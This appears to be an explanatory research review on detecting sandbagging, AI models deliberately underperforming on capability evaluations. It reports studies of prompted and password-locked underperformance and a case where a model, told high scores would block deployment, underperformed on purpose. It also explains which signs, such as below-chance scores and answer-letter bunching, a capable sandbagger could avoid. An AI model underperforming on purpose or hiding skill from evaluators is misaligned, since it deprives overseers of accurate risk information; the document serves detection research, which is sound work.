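# Behavioral signs that an AI model is underperforming on purpose

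## What is sandbagging, and what makes a pattern of failure a sign of it?

Sandbagging is when an AI model deliberately scores below its real capability on an evaluation. The purpose may be the model's own or that of the developer who trained it. The term comes from competitive sport, where a sandbagger plays below their ability to gain an advantage later. In AI, the concern is with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and especially with tests by developers and government institutes of whether these models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A model that fails such a test may lack the skill or may be holding back, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

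The alternative to sandbagging is genuine inability, meaning that the model could not do the task even if it tried and had a good prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes this more exact with an informal account of capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the skill itself, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French-English dictionary. On this account, a model is genuinely unable only if every reasonable prompt fails. Inability is therefore very hard to prove, because nobody can try every prompt.

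A low score can also result from poor elicitation. Elicitation means prompting, training and any other means evaluators use to bring out a model's full capability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models were capable of better answers, but they were not sandbagging unless somebody intended them to give worse ones. Poor elicitation is an alternative explanation for nearly every suspicious score.

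### Why a low score carries weight

A high score is better evidence of a model's ability than a low score is of inability. A model that solves a hard problem must be able to solve it (unless it had seen the answer before), but one that fails might succeed on another try or with a different prompt. Yet people find the failures reassuring. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to trigger conditional safety plans. If a model hides its skill, the developer may release it with fewer safeguards than it needs, and neither users nor outside parties will understand the risk. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, extends the concern to policy decisions based on the same results.

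The deception could also start with the company that develops the model. Greenblatt and colleagues imagine an AI company deceiving its auditors as Volkswagen deceived regulators by hiding its cars' high emissions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to bring out a model's full skill, using elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during evaluation. The requirement does not explain how an auditor can recognise a model that is still holding back.

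### Told, trained, or acting for its own reasons

A model can come to underperform in three quite different ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest reason for a model to underperform on purpose is that someone tells it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early sandbagging experiment in which the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, told the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The same model readily gave the right answers under control instructions. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told the model more generally to underperform on purpose and act like a much weaker one. These experiments are easy to run and show what a model does when it tries to look weak, but the model has no reason to hide anything from the person who gave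 the order.

Training can also make a model underperform without any instruction at test time. A malicious developer might do this to fool evaluators. Taylor and colleagues also describe two ways it could happen by mistake. A developer may try to erase a dangerous skill with a shallow method that only suppresses it. Or the developer may train the model to stop refusing requests but penalise only open refusals, and the model may instead learn to give answers that are bad in less obvious ways.

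People worry most about a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, for instance because it works out that a high score would lead to restrictions on it. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment that partly fits this case. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research and let it learn that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model then did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers had not told it to fail, but they had supplied both the goal and the threat. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a similar result with OpenAI's o3 model and a chemistry test.

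*White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* names two requirements for effective sandbagging: the drop in score has to be plausible, and the model has to recognise when to underperform, consistently across repeated runs of an evaluation. Instructions or training can take care of the second requirement, and training can also take care of the first, but a model acting for its own reasons would have to manage both itself. That might make it easier to catch, particularly if it reasons about the plan in text that evaluators can read. Taylor and colleagues note that it might also be harder to catch, since a model that reasons about its strategy could adapt to the evaluators' methods. Nearly all the measurements so far come from models that researchers told or trained to fail, and it is unclear whether this makes sandbagging look easier or harder to catch than it would be in a model acting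 for its own reasons.

### Models with a known answer

To test whether a detector works, researchers need some models they know are sandbagging and some they know are not. Greenblatt and colleagues note that only a few natural cases are known in which a model had a capability that ordinary prompting failed to show. Researchers therefore make their own test cases by deliberately prompting or training models to show a behavior. These models are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

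The standard organism for sandbagging is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced. It underperforms unless a certain string or cue is in its input. The construction is short:

1. Take a set of problems and collect two answers to each, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model.
2. Make two copies of every problem, and add a password to one of them.
3. Train the model to give the strong answer when the password is there and the weak answer when it is missing.

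In one of their experiments, a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion unless it was given a password. Anyone with the password can therefore measure how well the model can code.

A password can therefore show that a model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game in which some researchers built sandbagging models and others tried to detect them. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. The gain had to be replicable and statistically significant on 100 samples, and the password could not hint at how to solve the task. The rules also barred a model that was not sandbagging from scoring more than 5 points below the model it was built from, because even in the laboratory Taylor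 and colleagues knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a skill.

Model organisms that rely on prompts give even less certainty that sandbagging occurred. Cacioli told three small models to underperform, and one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave the same answer as before on 62 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the subject. An experimenter who labels every such run "sandbagging" will count detector misses on runs where the model hardly underperformed. Password-locked models avoid this problem, but they can hard-code a simple switch, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a capability hidden for other reasons might depend on context in far more complicated ways.

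### A sign is a comparison

A signature, as the term is used here, is a pattern in a model's behavior that is more probable if the model is sandbagging than if it is unable to do the task. People tend to skip the second part of this comparison, but a suspicious set of wrong answers is not enough without an account of how a model that was trying but lacked the ability would have failed.

Sometimes we can work out from theory alone what real inability looks like. Clinical psychologists have long used forced-choice tests to detect patients who feign memory loss or other impairments, and Cacioli sets out the logic. If patients truly cannot answer two-option questions, they will guess and be right about half the time. A patient who scores well below half must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them, which takes more knowledge than guessing. The inference is strong because everyone agrees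 that ignorance on such a test produces scores near chance.

Few patterns come with such a precise prediction, and honest language models do not guess evenly among the options. On questions with ten options, one of the models in Cacioli's study, Phi-3.5-mini, chose the last option 18.8 percent of the time under ordinary instructions, nearly twice its even share. That is the model's normal behavior, though it would look like a sign of sandbagging if compared with random guessing. Before interpreting the score, an evaluator would run a validity check of the sort that *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends, to see whether the responses reflect engagement with each question or a habit that ignores its content. If the habit dominates, the score is weak evidence of skill, and finding the habit does not show what caused it.

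When theory can't predict how a weak model would fail, researchers compare the suspect model's failures with those of a reference model that they know is genuinely weak. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a model whose score they had pushed down with a smaller model from the same family. They checked whether the reduced model hit the score they had requested, lost accuracy on hard questions as the smaller model does, and made the same kinds of errors. To compare the kinds of errors, they used only questions that the original model answers correctly, so that a mistake reflects withheld rather than missing skill.

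Gan and colleagues caution that any such verdict depends on the chosen reference model, the set of tasks and the way of sorting errors. A model that is weak in general can still be the wrong reference for a particular task. On a tic-tac-toe task in the auditing game, the small reference model scored 97 percent, surprisingly high compared with some much larger models, so an honest larger model could look like a sandbagger by comparison.

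### How much a flag is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the comparison. It is the probability of the pattern if the model is sandbagging, divided by the probability of the same pattern if the model is honest. A ratio of 1 means that the pattern carries no information. A ratio of 9 means that sandbagging models show it nine times as often. The ratio feeds into a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

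odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × likelihood ratio

Many detectors give only a yes or a no, and two rates describe their accuracy. The detection rate is the share of sandbagging models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest models that it flags. The likelihood ratio for a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

Even a confession can have a low likelihood ratio. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports putting eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including ordinary models with nothing to confess. Among the ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to six of the questions, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to three, and three others to none. If a true sandbagger always said yes, and honest models said yes as often as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of only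 11/6, or about 1.8. Eleven questions are a small sample, but an admission that sounds damning may still be very weak evidence.

A much better test might catch 90 percent of sandbagging models and wrongly flag 10 percent of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, the test would flag 18 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 honest models. So 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16 percent, would be sandbagging. The odds rule gives the same result, since multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 49 by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 9 to 49.

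The flag is still useful. It raised the probability of sandbagging from 2 percent to 16, and only 2 of the 884 unflagged models are sandbaggers. This is reason enough to look at a flagged model again, but 16 percent is too low to justify accusing anyone.

Researchers have measured rates close to these. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given its estimated ability. They set the false-positive rate at 10 percent and called this a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine unnecessarily. The test caught 90 percent of runs in which a model changed its behavior on one category of questions, and 97 percent of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. When the model changed its behavior on every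 question, the test caught only 35 percent. In the population of 1,000, that last rate would give 7 true flags among 105. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular test and a particular style of sandbagging. Unlike a capability test, the benchmark consisted of harmful requests, and the researchers prompted the models to act with maximum caution, so the change showed up as extra refusals.

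The answer depends most on the base rate, the share of sandbagging models in the population before anyone runs a test. The table keeps the test's 90 and 10 percent figures fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Sandbagging models per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flagged models that are sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
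| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 86% |

Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Experiments cannot show this, because the experimenter decides how many sandbaggers to include. In the final round of the auditing game, two in five models were sandbagging, as in the bottom row. A detector that looks trustworthy there could be wrong about most of its flags where sandbagging is rare. Counting flags in the field does not help much either. If none of the 1,000 models were sandbagging, the test would still flag about 100, give or take 9 or 10 by chance. The 116 flags in the example are only slightly outside that range, and the calculation assumes that the two error rates, measured on artificial organisms, hold for real models. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from their ten organisms.

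A lower false-positive rate makes a test's flags much more reliable. If the test in the example flagged 1 percent of honest models and still caught 18 sandbaggers, about 65 percent of its flags would be correct. However, a stricter threshold usually misses more sandbaggers. The below-chance score of the clinical tests is the extreme case of this tradeoff. Cacioli describes it as a near-certain sign of feigning on two-option questions, but one that seldom appears even among people who are feigning. If a sign of this type appeared in 5 percent of sandbagging models and 0.1 percent of honest ones, its likelihood ratio would be 50 when present and about 0.95 when absent, so its absence would barely change the odds that a model is sandbagging.

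Clinicians respond by combining several tests, and auditors of AI models can do the same. But they can multiply the likelihood ratios of two signs only if, among sandbagging models and among honest models separately, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of the other. If two signs meet this condition and each has a ratio of 9, the combined ratio is 81, and the 2 percent suspicion in the example rises to 62 percent. If the second sign follows automatically from the first, the combined ratio is still 9, and the suspicion rises only to 16 percent.

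Gan and colleagues trained a model to score lower on multiple-choice questions, and the training mostly raised the model's preference for one answer letter. This preference concentrated its wrong answers on that letter and also made it miss easy questions, so its failures followed difficulty less closely than those of the weak reference model. These two patterns largely have one cause, so they are not independent findings, though an auditor might list them separately. An honest model with a strong preference for one letter could show both.

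Signs that respond to different things are more useful together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a second test, which compares a model's estimated ability with its own past record. Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97 percent of runs in every style the researchers tried, including the one the first test mostly missed. However, flagging a model whenever either test fires also flags more honest models. If two independent tests each flag 10 percent of honest models, together they flag 19 percent. At a detection rate of 95 percent, the likelihood ratio of a flag is then 5, lower than the 9 for the single test in the example, even though fewer sandbaggers escape.

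Each of the following signs needs its own comparison with honest failure:

- The model gets fewer multiple-choice questions right than a strategy that made no use of the correct answers could expect to.
- Its answers bunch on one letter or position.
- Its errors ignore difficulty, so that it misses easy items it should get while solving harder ones.
- It fails on dangerous capabilities and does well on harmless skills that call for similar knowledge.
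- Its score falls closer to a target or threshold than chance would explain.
- It does worse when the setting looks like a test.

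## What can wrong answers on multiple-choice tests reveal?

Wrong answers on a multiple-choice test can reveal knowledge if there are too many for guessing to explain. Psychologists use this method, called symptom validity testing, with people suspected of feigning an impairment.

*Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1987 case report about a 53-year-old woman. On each of 100 trials, her examiners showed her either a black pen or a yellow pencil and then asked which one she had seen. She got 37 right. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 50 right, and would score 37 or lower only about 6 times in 1,000. She had probably remembered the object on many of the trials and named the other one.

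Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes an even simpler test, given to a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Random guessing produces ten wrong choices in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

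### Most people who feign do not score that low

Liu and colleagues gave 150 people a 24-question memory test. On each question, the participant saw a black-and-white design for five seconds, waited another five, and chose between two designs. The researchers asked some healthy volunteers to imagine that they were seeking compensation for a car accident and that doing worse on the test would bring them more money.

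| Group | People | Average score out of 24 | Share scoring under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, trying their best | 40 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Healthy, feigning on instruction | 40 | 12.2 | 95% |
| Severe brain injury, trying their best | 40 | 22.5 | 5% |
| Severe brain injury, feigning | 30 | 11.6 | 93% |

Both feigning groups averaged about 12 correct answers, which is what guessing would give. To score clearly below chance, a person had to get 7 or fewer right, which guessers do about 3 percent of the time. The feigners' scores had a standard deviation of about 3, so most scored above 7, and a rule that flagged only scores clearly below chance would have missed them.

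The cutoff of 18 worked much better because patients who tried their best rarely scored below it, even after severe brain injuries. But the cutoff was set by comparison with honest patients, so it is only as good as the choice of those patients. In *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Bigler (2014) treats a score significantly below chance as the defining sign of feigning and warns that scores below the cutoff but far above chance are hard to interpret.

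The detection rates in the table are probably higher than they would be in practice. Liu and colleagues admitted patients to the feigning group only if they had already scored significantly below chance on a similar test and two experts agreed that they were feigning, so the study left out the doubtful cases. Even these patients averaged about chance on the new test, so people who score below chance once do not reliably do it again.

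Feigners can score near chance in different ways. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many feigners randomize their answers on purpose, and forced-choice tests then miss them. The healthy feigners in Liu and colleagues' study averaged 8 of 12 on the easy questions and 4 of 12 on the hard ones. Their total of 12 of 24 looked like guessing, although they scored above chance on the easy questions and below chance on the hard ones.

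### What coaching does

Lawyers sometimes tell their clients how these tests work. To measure the effect of such coaching, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, asked three groups of healthy people to fake a brain injury. One group received only a story about a car accident, another also learned the usual symptoms, and a third learned the symptoms and received advice on taking the tests, such as not to do too badly. Everyone then took a test with 100 two-option questions about line drawings.

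Learning the symptoms made little difference, so the researchers combined the first two groups. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10 percent of real patients, the test caught 63 percent of the 59 people in the combined group and 42 percent of the 31 who had received advice on the tests. Flags were therefore about six times as common in the combined group as among real patients, and about four times as common in the advised group. A stricter cutoff caught 88 percent of the combined group and 68 percent of the advised group, but it also flagged 27 percent of the patients and nearly half of the healthy people who were trying their best.

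Even the uncoached feigners averaged well over 80 correct answers out of 100, far above the 50 expected from guessing, and most of them failed without scoring below chance. Language models train on large parts of the internet, so their training data probably includes descriptions of these tests. A capable model may therefore resemble the coached group more than the others.

### The lowest score that ignorance can explain

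Test questions for AI models usually have four or more options, and the correct answers are often spread unevenly over the letters. Gan and colleagues derive a baseline for such tests called the answer-key floor, which is the lowest expected score a strategy can get without using the correct answers.

Let p_c be the share of questions on which letter c is correct, and let q_c be the share of questions on which the model chooses c. If its choices have nothing to do with the correct answers, the probability that a question has c as its answer and the model also chooses c is p_c × q_c. For four options, adding these up gives:

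expected score = p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D

The four q values add up to 1, so the expected score is a weighted average of the p values. An average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, so the lowest possible expected score is the smallest p_c.

Suppose A is correct on 20 percent of the questions, B and C on 25 percent each, and D on 30 percent. A model that always answers D will score 30 percent, one that picks letters evenly at random will average 25 percent, and one that always answers A will score 20 percent. That is the lowest expected score for any model that chooses letters without regard to the questions. If every letter is correct equally often, the lowest expected score is 25 percent with four options and 10 percent with ten.

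A guesser can still fall below the floor through bad luck, so the evaluator has to calculate how likely that is. Suppose a model gets 12 out of 100 four-option questions right on a test with a balanced key. The probability that a guesser gets exactly k right is

C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are right. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 12 gives 0.00103, or about 1 in 970. With the uneven key in the example above, the floor is 20 percent, and the same calculation gives 0.025, or about 1 in 40. An evaluator who assumed a balanced key without checking could make the result look about 25 times more improbable than it is.

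About one in 1,000 guessers would score 12 or lower on the balanced test, so evaluators who run many tests need a stricter threshold.

A weak model that tries will usually do better than a guesser. The smallest model that Gan and colleagues used to calibrate their questions had 0.6 billion parameters and got 51 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, on a test with a floor of 23.7 percent. A score of 12 percent would be far harder to explain by bad luck for a model like that than for a guesser.

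### Honest ways to fall below the floor

The formula assumes that the model always picks one of the letters. Suppose a model refuses half of the 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 50 right. It scored 24 percent on the questions it answered, about what guessing would produce, but a grader who counts refusals as errors will report 12 percent. Cacioli left refusals out of the main analysis for this reason, then checked whether counting them as errors changed the result. Gan and colleagues' prompts told models to give a complete answer every time.

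Some wrong options are also more attractive than the right one. Question writers often base them on common mistakes, and a model that has learned the mistake will choose the wrong option while trying its best. A model that prefers short options will also tend to choose wrong ones if the correct option is usually the longest. In both cases the model's choices depend on where the correct answer is, so the floor doesn't apply, even though the model is hiding nothing. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same questions to a weak reference model. If that model also scores below the floor, the questions are probably the cause.

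Cacioli adds that a language model might score below chance because of how its software turns probabilities into answers, or because it is following an instruction. There are fewer alternative explanations when a person scores below chance on a two-option test.

If the evaluator can rule out the innocent explanations, a score below the floor proves that the model used information about the correct answers to avoid them. It does not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone. A user may have asked for wrong answers, or a developer may have trained the model on a reversed answer key. Similarly, *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* explains that a clinician who has established that a patient is feigning still has to assess the patient's motives. In a dangerous-capability test, though, the finding matters whatever the motive, because the score understates what the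 model knows.

### Small models that were told to fail

Cacioli tested whether language models score below chance when told to underperform. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Three small models answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered 500 questions per subject under each of four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in all. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not write out their reasoning.

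The plan required at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject to fall significantly below the 10 percent chance level when Cacioli told the models to underperform. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent, for Llama-3-8B in law.

Some of the other instructions were more specific about how to answer badly, and one told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four subjects.

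| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0–63.2% | 26.8–61.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4–57.6% | 15.6–41.8% | 10.8–34.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7–62.6% | 22.4–60.4% | 3.0–8.4% |

Qwen scored 2.4 percent in economics, or about 4 right answers on some 167 questions, where guessing would give about 17. Both Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid correct answers when an instruction spelled out what to do. The evidence is much weaker in law, where Qwen scored 12.0 percent and Phi 8.4 percent, neither clearly below chance on so few questions.

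Cacioli's explanation is that "underperform" is a vague goal. A model can satisfy it by adding a few mistakes or answering carelessly, without working out the right answer and then choosing another. Phi, like Qwen, mostly kept its earlier answers. Llama changed many answers when told to underperform but did not score below chance under any instruction, so it may be unable to invert its answers reliably.

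Even very low scores don't show how well a model would do if it tried. If Qwen had avoided every answer it knew in economics and guessed on the rest, its score of 2.4 percent would imply that it knew 76 percent of the answers, but it got only 55 percent right under ordinary instructions. Picking the least likely option is easier than picking the right one, because a model will avoid the correct answer as long as it finds some other option less plausible. A model may therefore need only partial knowledge to score below the floor.

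Cacioli limits the negative result to small models given an openly stated instruction, and larger models can behave differently. When Gan and colleagues asked two frontier models to underperform, the models' scores fell to 1.2 percent, far below the floor.

### Answers that bunch on one letter

Llama responded differently to the instruction to underperform. It chose E on 31.8 percent of the questions and F on 26.1 percent, regardless of where the correct answer was. In physics, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher than under ordinary instructions when the correct answer was E, and 22.7 points lower when it was A.

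Cacioli summarizes such bunching with the entropy of the answer positions:

position entropy = −Σ q_c log q_c / log k

Here k is the number of options. The entropy is 1 if the model uses all positions equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. With ten options, a model that puts half its answers in one position and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.78. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* compares the purpose of this measure to that of the validity scales in the MMPI-3, a personality questionnaire. Psychologists check those scales before interpreting the rest of the answers.

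The pilot always listed the options in the same order, so Llama may have chosen E and F because of something in the wrong options listed there. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the options. If a question's options moved three places, for example, the text at A appeared at D and the text at J appeared at C. The same three models answered the same 2,000 questions with the original and the rotated options, once under ordinary instructions and once under instructions to underperform.

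Only Llama changed its behavior enough to qualify for the main analysis. Its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent, its position entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681, and it chose E on 51.2 percent of the questions. After the rotation put new text at E, Llama still chose E on 49.9 percent of the questions, so its preference had stayed with the position.

The preregistered test required that, on more than half of the questions, Llama choose the same letter before and after the answer options were rotated. It did so on only 37.3 percent. On another 19.7 percent, it chose the same answer text in its new position, and on the remaining 43.0 percent it did neither. The result was ambiguous under the rules fixed in advance. A further check, with some randomness in how the model chose its answers, also left the mechanism unclear.

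Cacioli concludes that the threshold was badly chosen, and a calculation supports this. If Llama had picked letters at random on both occasions, in the proportions it used, the letters would have matched on about 31 percent of the questions, which is not much lower than the observed 37.3 percent. Bunching was stable across the whole test, but which questions Llama answered with E changed when the options moved.

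Llama strongly favored certain letters, but its answers still showed some of its ordinary skill. When E was correct, it chose E 72.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent overall. Its total score of 21.7 percent was also roughly twice what favoring those letters alone would have produced.

All this evidence comes from one model following one explicit instruction. Cacioli does not know how often honest models would show a similar drop in entropy, and suggests that other stressful or hostile instructions might cause one. Replication is also a concern, because Phi's preferred answer changed between experiments. In the pilot, Phi favored the last option, J, whether or not it was told to underperform. In the follow-up, with the options rotated, it chose D most often when told to underperform.

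### The same habit after training

Gan and colleagues found bunching in models that they had trained, rather than told, to do worse. They assembled 1,985 problems in mathematics, coding, multiple-choice reasoning and software tool use. They mainly studied Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that got about 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. Their reference model was Qwen3-1.7B, a naturally weaker model that got about 73 percent right.

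The researchers trained the larger model to imitate the smaller one's answers, including its mistakes. They stored the effect of this training in a small set of extra weights, which they could add to the original model at any strength. At strength 0 the model behaved as before, at strength 1 it used the weights as trained, and higher strengths exaggerated the change. By adjusting the strength, the researchers could lower the model's score in steps and watch how its mistakes changed.

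The reduced model answered D more often as its accuracy fell. When its accuracy was close to the reference model's, it chose D 46 percent of the time, while the reference model chose no letter more than about 28 percent of the time. At 50 percent accuracy, it chose D 74 percent of the time. At the deepest reduction, up to 97 percent of the new errors were D answers, and the score had dropped to 23.7 percent, exactly the share of questions on which D was correct. A model that always gives the same letter scores that letter's share of the key, so answering this way cannot lower its score below that share.

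The favored letter had little to do with the questions or the training answers. Two Llama models put through the same procedure came to answer mostly A. The weak model that supplied the training answers used all four letters at fairly similar rates. When the researchers shuffled the text of the options, the reduced Qwen model still answered D about two-thirds of the time.

To find the cause, Gan and colleagues looked at the raw scores that the model assigns to each letter before it answers. At a low strength, the training had raised the score of D by an average of 1.14 and changed the others much less. Most of the answers that changed were on questions where the scores of the model's top two letters had been close. Correcting for the average shift raised accuracy from 53 to 73 percent in a model that had originally scored 89 percent, so the model still had much of the skill it appeared to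 have lost. A bias toward one letter may be the easiest way for training to lower accuracy.

Six open models, each tested at two settings, served as the natural comparison, and none put more than 30 percent of its answers on one letter. All six came from the Qwen family, so the apparent gap between them and the reduced Qwen model may not hold for other families. When the reduced model was as accurate as the weak reference, it put 46 percent of its answers on one letter. Relative to an even share, that is no stronger than the preference Phi showed for the last option when answering honestly in Cacioli's pilot. A share of 74 or 97 percent is much harder to explain as an honest preference, but it appeared only after the model had lost far more accuracy.

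Whether a model's answers bunch on particular letters also depends on how it comes to underperform. When Gan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, a frontier model, to answer as a beginner student, its accuracy fell from 97 to 32 percent. But its score stayed above the floor, and it used no letter for more than 29 percent of its answers, so neither measure would have revealed the underperformance.

### Whether the mistakes themselves look different

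The kind of mistake in a wrong answer may also be revealing. A precedent comes from a study of people, *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* (Schindler, Kissler and colleagues, 2013). Participants saw 20 faces and then tried to pick them out from a mixture with 20 new ones. Eleven people who were claiming compensation, and who were probable feigners according to another test, did about as badly overall as 13 patients with dementia.

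Although the two groups performed similarly overall, they made different errors. The suspected feigners denied having seen about 9 of the 20 familiar faces, compared with about 5 for the patients with dementia. The patients claimed to recognize about 7 new faces, compared with about 4 for the suspected feigners. Schindler and colleagues suggest that feigners wrongly imagine that memory loss makes everything seem new, whereas many people with real memory disorders find new things vaguely familiar. The groups were small, and nobody could be certain who was feigning.

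Gan and colleagues looked for a comparable difference between their reduced model and the weak reference. Two annotators labeled 740 written answers without knowing which system produced them, sorting the mistakes into categories such as calculation, method and comprehension errors. Their agreement was very high, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

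On the multiple-choice questions, the error categories did not distinguish the two models. Method errors made up 40 percent of the reduced model's mistakes and 41 percent of the reference model's, and comprehension errors made up 42 and 40 percent, respectively. This may be because the reduced model had learned from a weaker model's actual answers, whereas a person feigning impairment has to guess what real impairment looks like.

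To check that the categories could detect a difference, the researchers included a deliberately sabotaged model. They measured the distance between two sets of errors on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Across all the tasks the annotators labeled, the sabotaged model was clearly separated from the reference, at a distance of 0.21. On the multiple-choice questions alone, the distance was only 0.024. The annotators might therefore have missed a modest difference on those questions, which makes the close match between the other two models weaker evidence than it appears.

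The reduced model also made natural-looking errors when it used software tools, where a model has to name a function and fill in its arguments instead of choosing a lettered answer. Of the reduced model's faulty arguments, 95 percent had a wrong value and 5 percent were missing, compared with 89 and 11 percent for the weak reference. The distance between the two models' errors was 0.09.

This result comes from Qwen models only. When Gan and colleagues tried to repeat it with Llama, the comparison was inconclusive because the weak reference got 5 percent of the tool tasks right and the reduced model's score collapsed at the lightest setting they tried. Even so, the Qwen result suggests that some of the strange errors on multiple-choice tests come from the format. Looking only for favored letters would not help an auditor with tests of tool use or long written answers, which have no letters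 to choose from.

### When neither sign appears

A capable model can avoid both signs by staying above the floor and spreading its errors over the options. Letter counts alone then can't distinguish it from a model that is actually weak. Cacioli expects bunching to become less useful as models grow more sophisticated, because it appeared in a model that took a shortcut instead of using the content of the questions to decide how to fail. Developers may also remove bunching unintentionally, since some researchers now train models to give the same answer regardless of the order of the options.

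## Do deliberate errors ignore how hard the items are?

A model that stays above the answer-key floor and spreads its wrong answers over the letters may still miss questions in a pattern that doesn't fit their difficulty. Honest test-takers get most of the easy questions right and fewer of the hard ones. A test-taker who fails on purpose may miss questions that even a weak test-taker could answer, then solve others that a weak test-taker could not. An evaluator who knows how hard each question is can look for this mismatch.

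### How people who feign handle easy and hard questions

Psychologists first tried the idea on people. Orthey and colleagues describe a test that Frederick and Foster published in 1991, with 100 two-option questions about relationships among abstract figures. Patients with real cognitive impairments could answer the easiest questions, but even unimpaired people had to guess on the hardest. Honest people's accuracy fell gradually as the questions got harder. People who were feigning impairment scored worse than chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones. Psychologists call a graph of accuracy against difficulty a performance curve.

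The two curves slope in opposite directions because knowing more answers raises an honest person's score but lowers the score of someone who deliberately misses every question they know. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions at some level of difficulty and guesses on the rest. With two options, half the guesses are right, so an honest person scores k + (1 − k)/2. A person who picks the wrong option whenever they know the right one gets credit only for lucky guesses and scores (1 − k)/2. Someone faking more carefully might answer half of the known questions correctly and half incorrectly, scoring k/2 + (1 − k)/2, which is 50 percent whatever k is.

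| Share of answers known | Honest | Avoids every known answer | Gets half of the known answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy questions) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% (hard questions) | 55% | 45% | 50% |

A person who knew none of the answers would also score 50 percent at every level of difficulty. So a careful feigner stands out only if the test includes questions that even severely impaired people can answer.

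Omer and Braw (2021) found a flat curve of this kind in *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*. They asked 77 healthy students to memorize sets of four, six or eight abstract patterns, then pick each pattern out of a pair. About half of the students did their best, and the others pretended that a car accident had damaged their memory. The honest students were less accurate with the larger sets, but those who were pretending did about equally well at every size.

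Both groups reported more mental effort on the larger sets, so the feigners knew that the task was getting harder. Omer and Braw had expected the feigners' accuracy to fall and suggest that it may already have been too low to fall further. In an earlier experiment with the same test, feigners averaged 53 percent, close to the flat 50 percent in the table.

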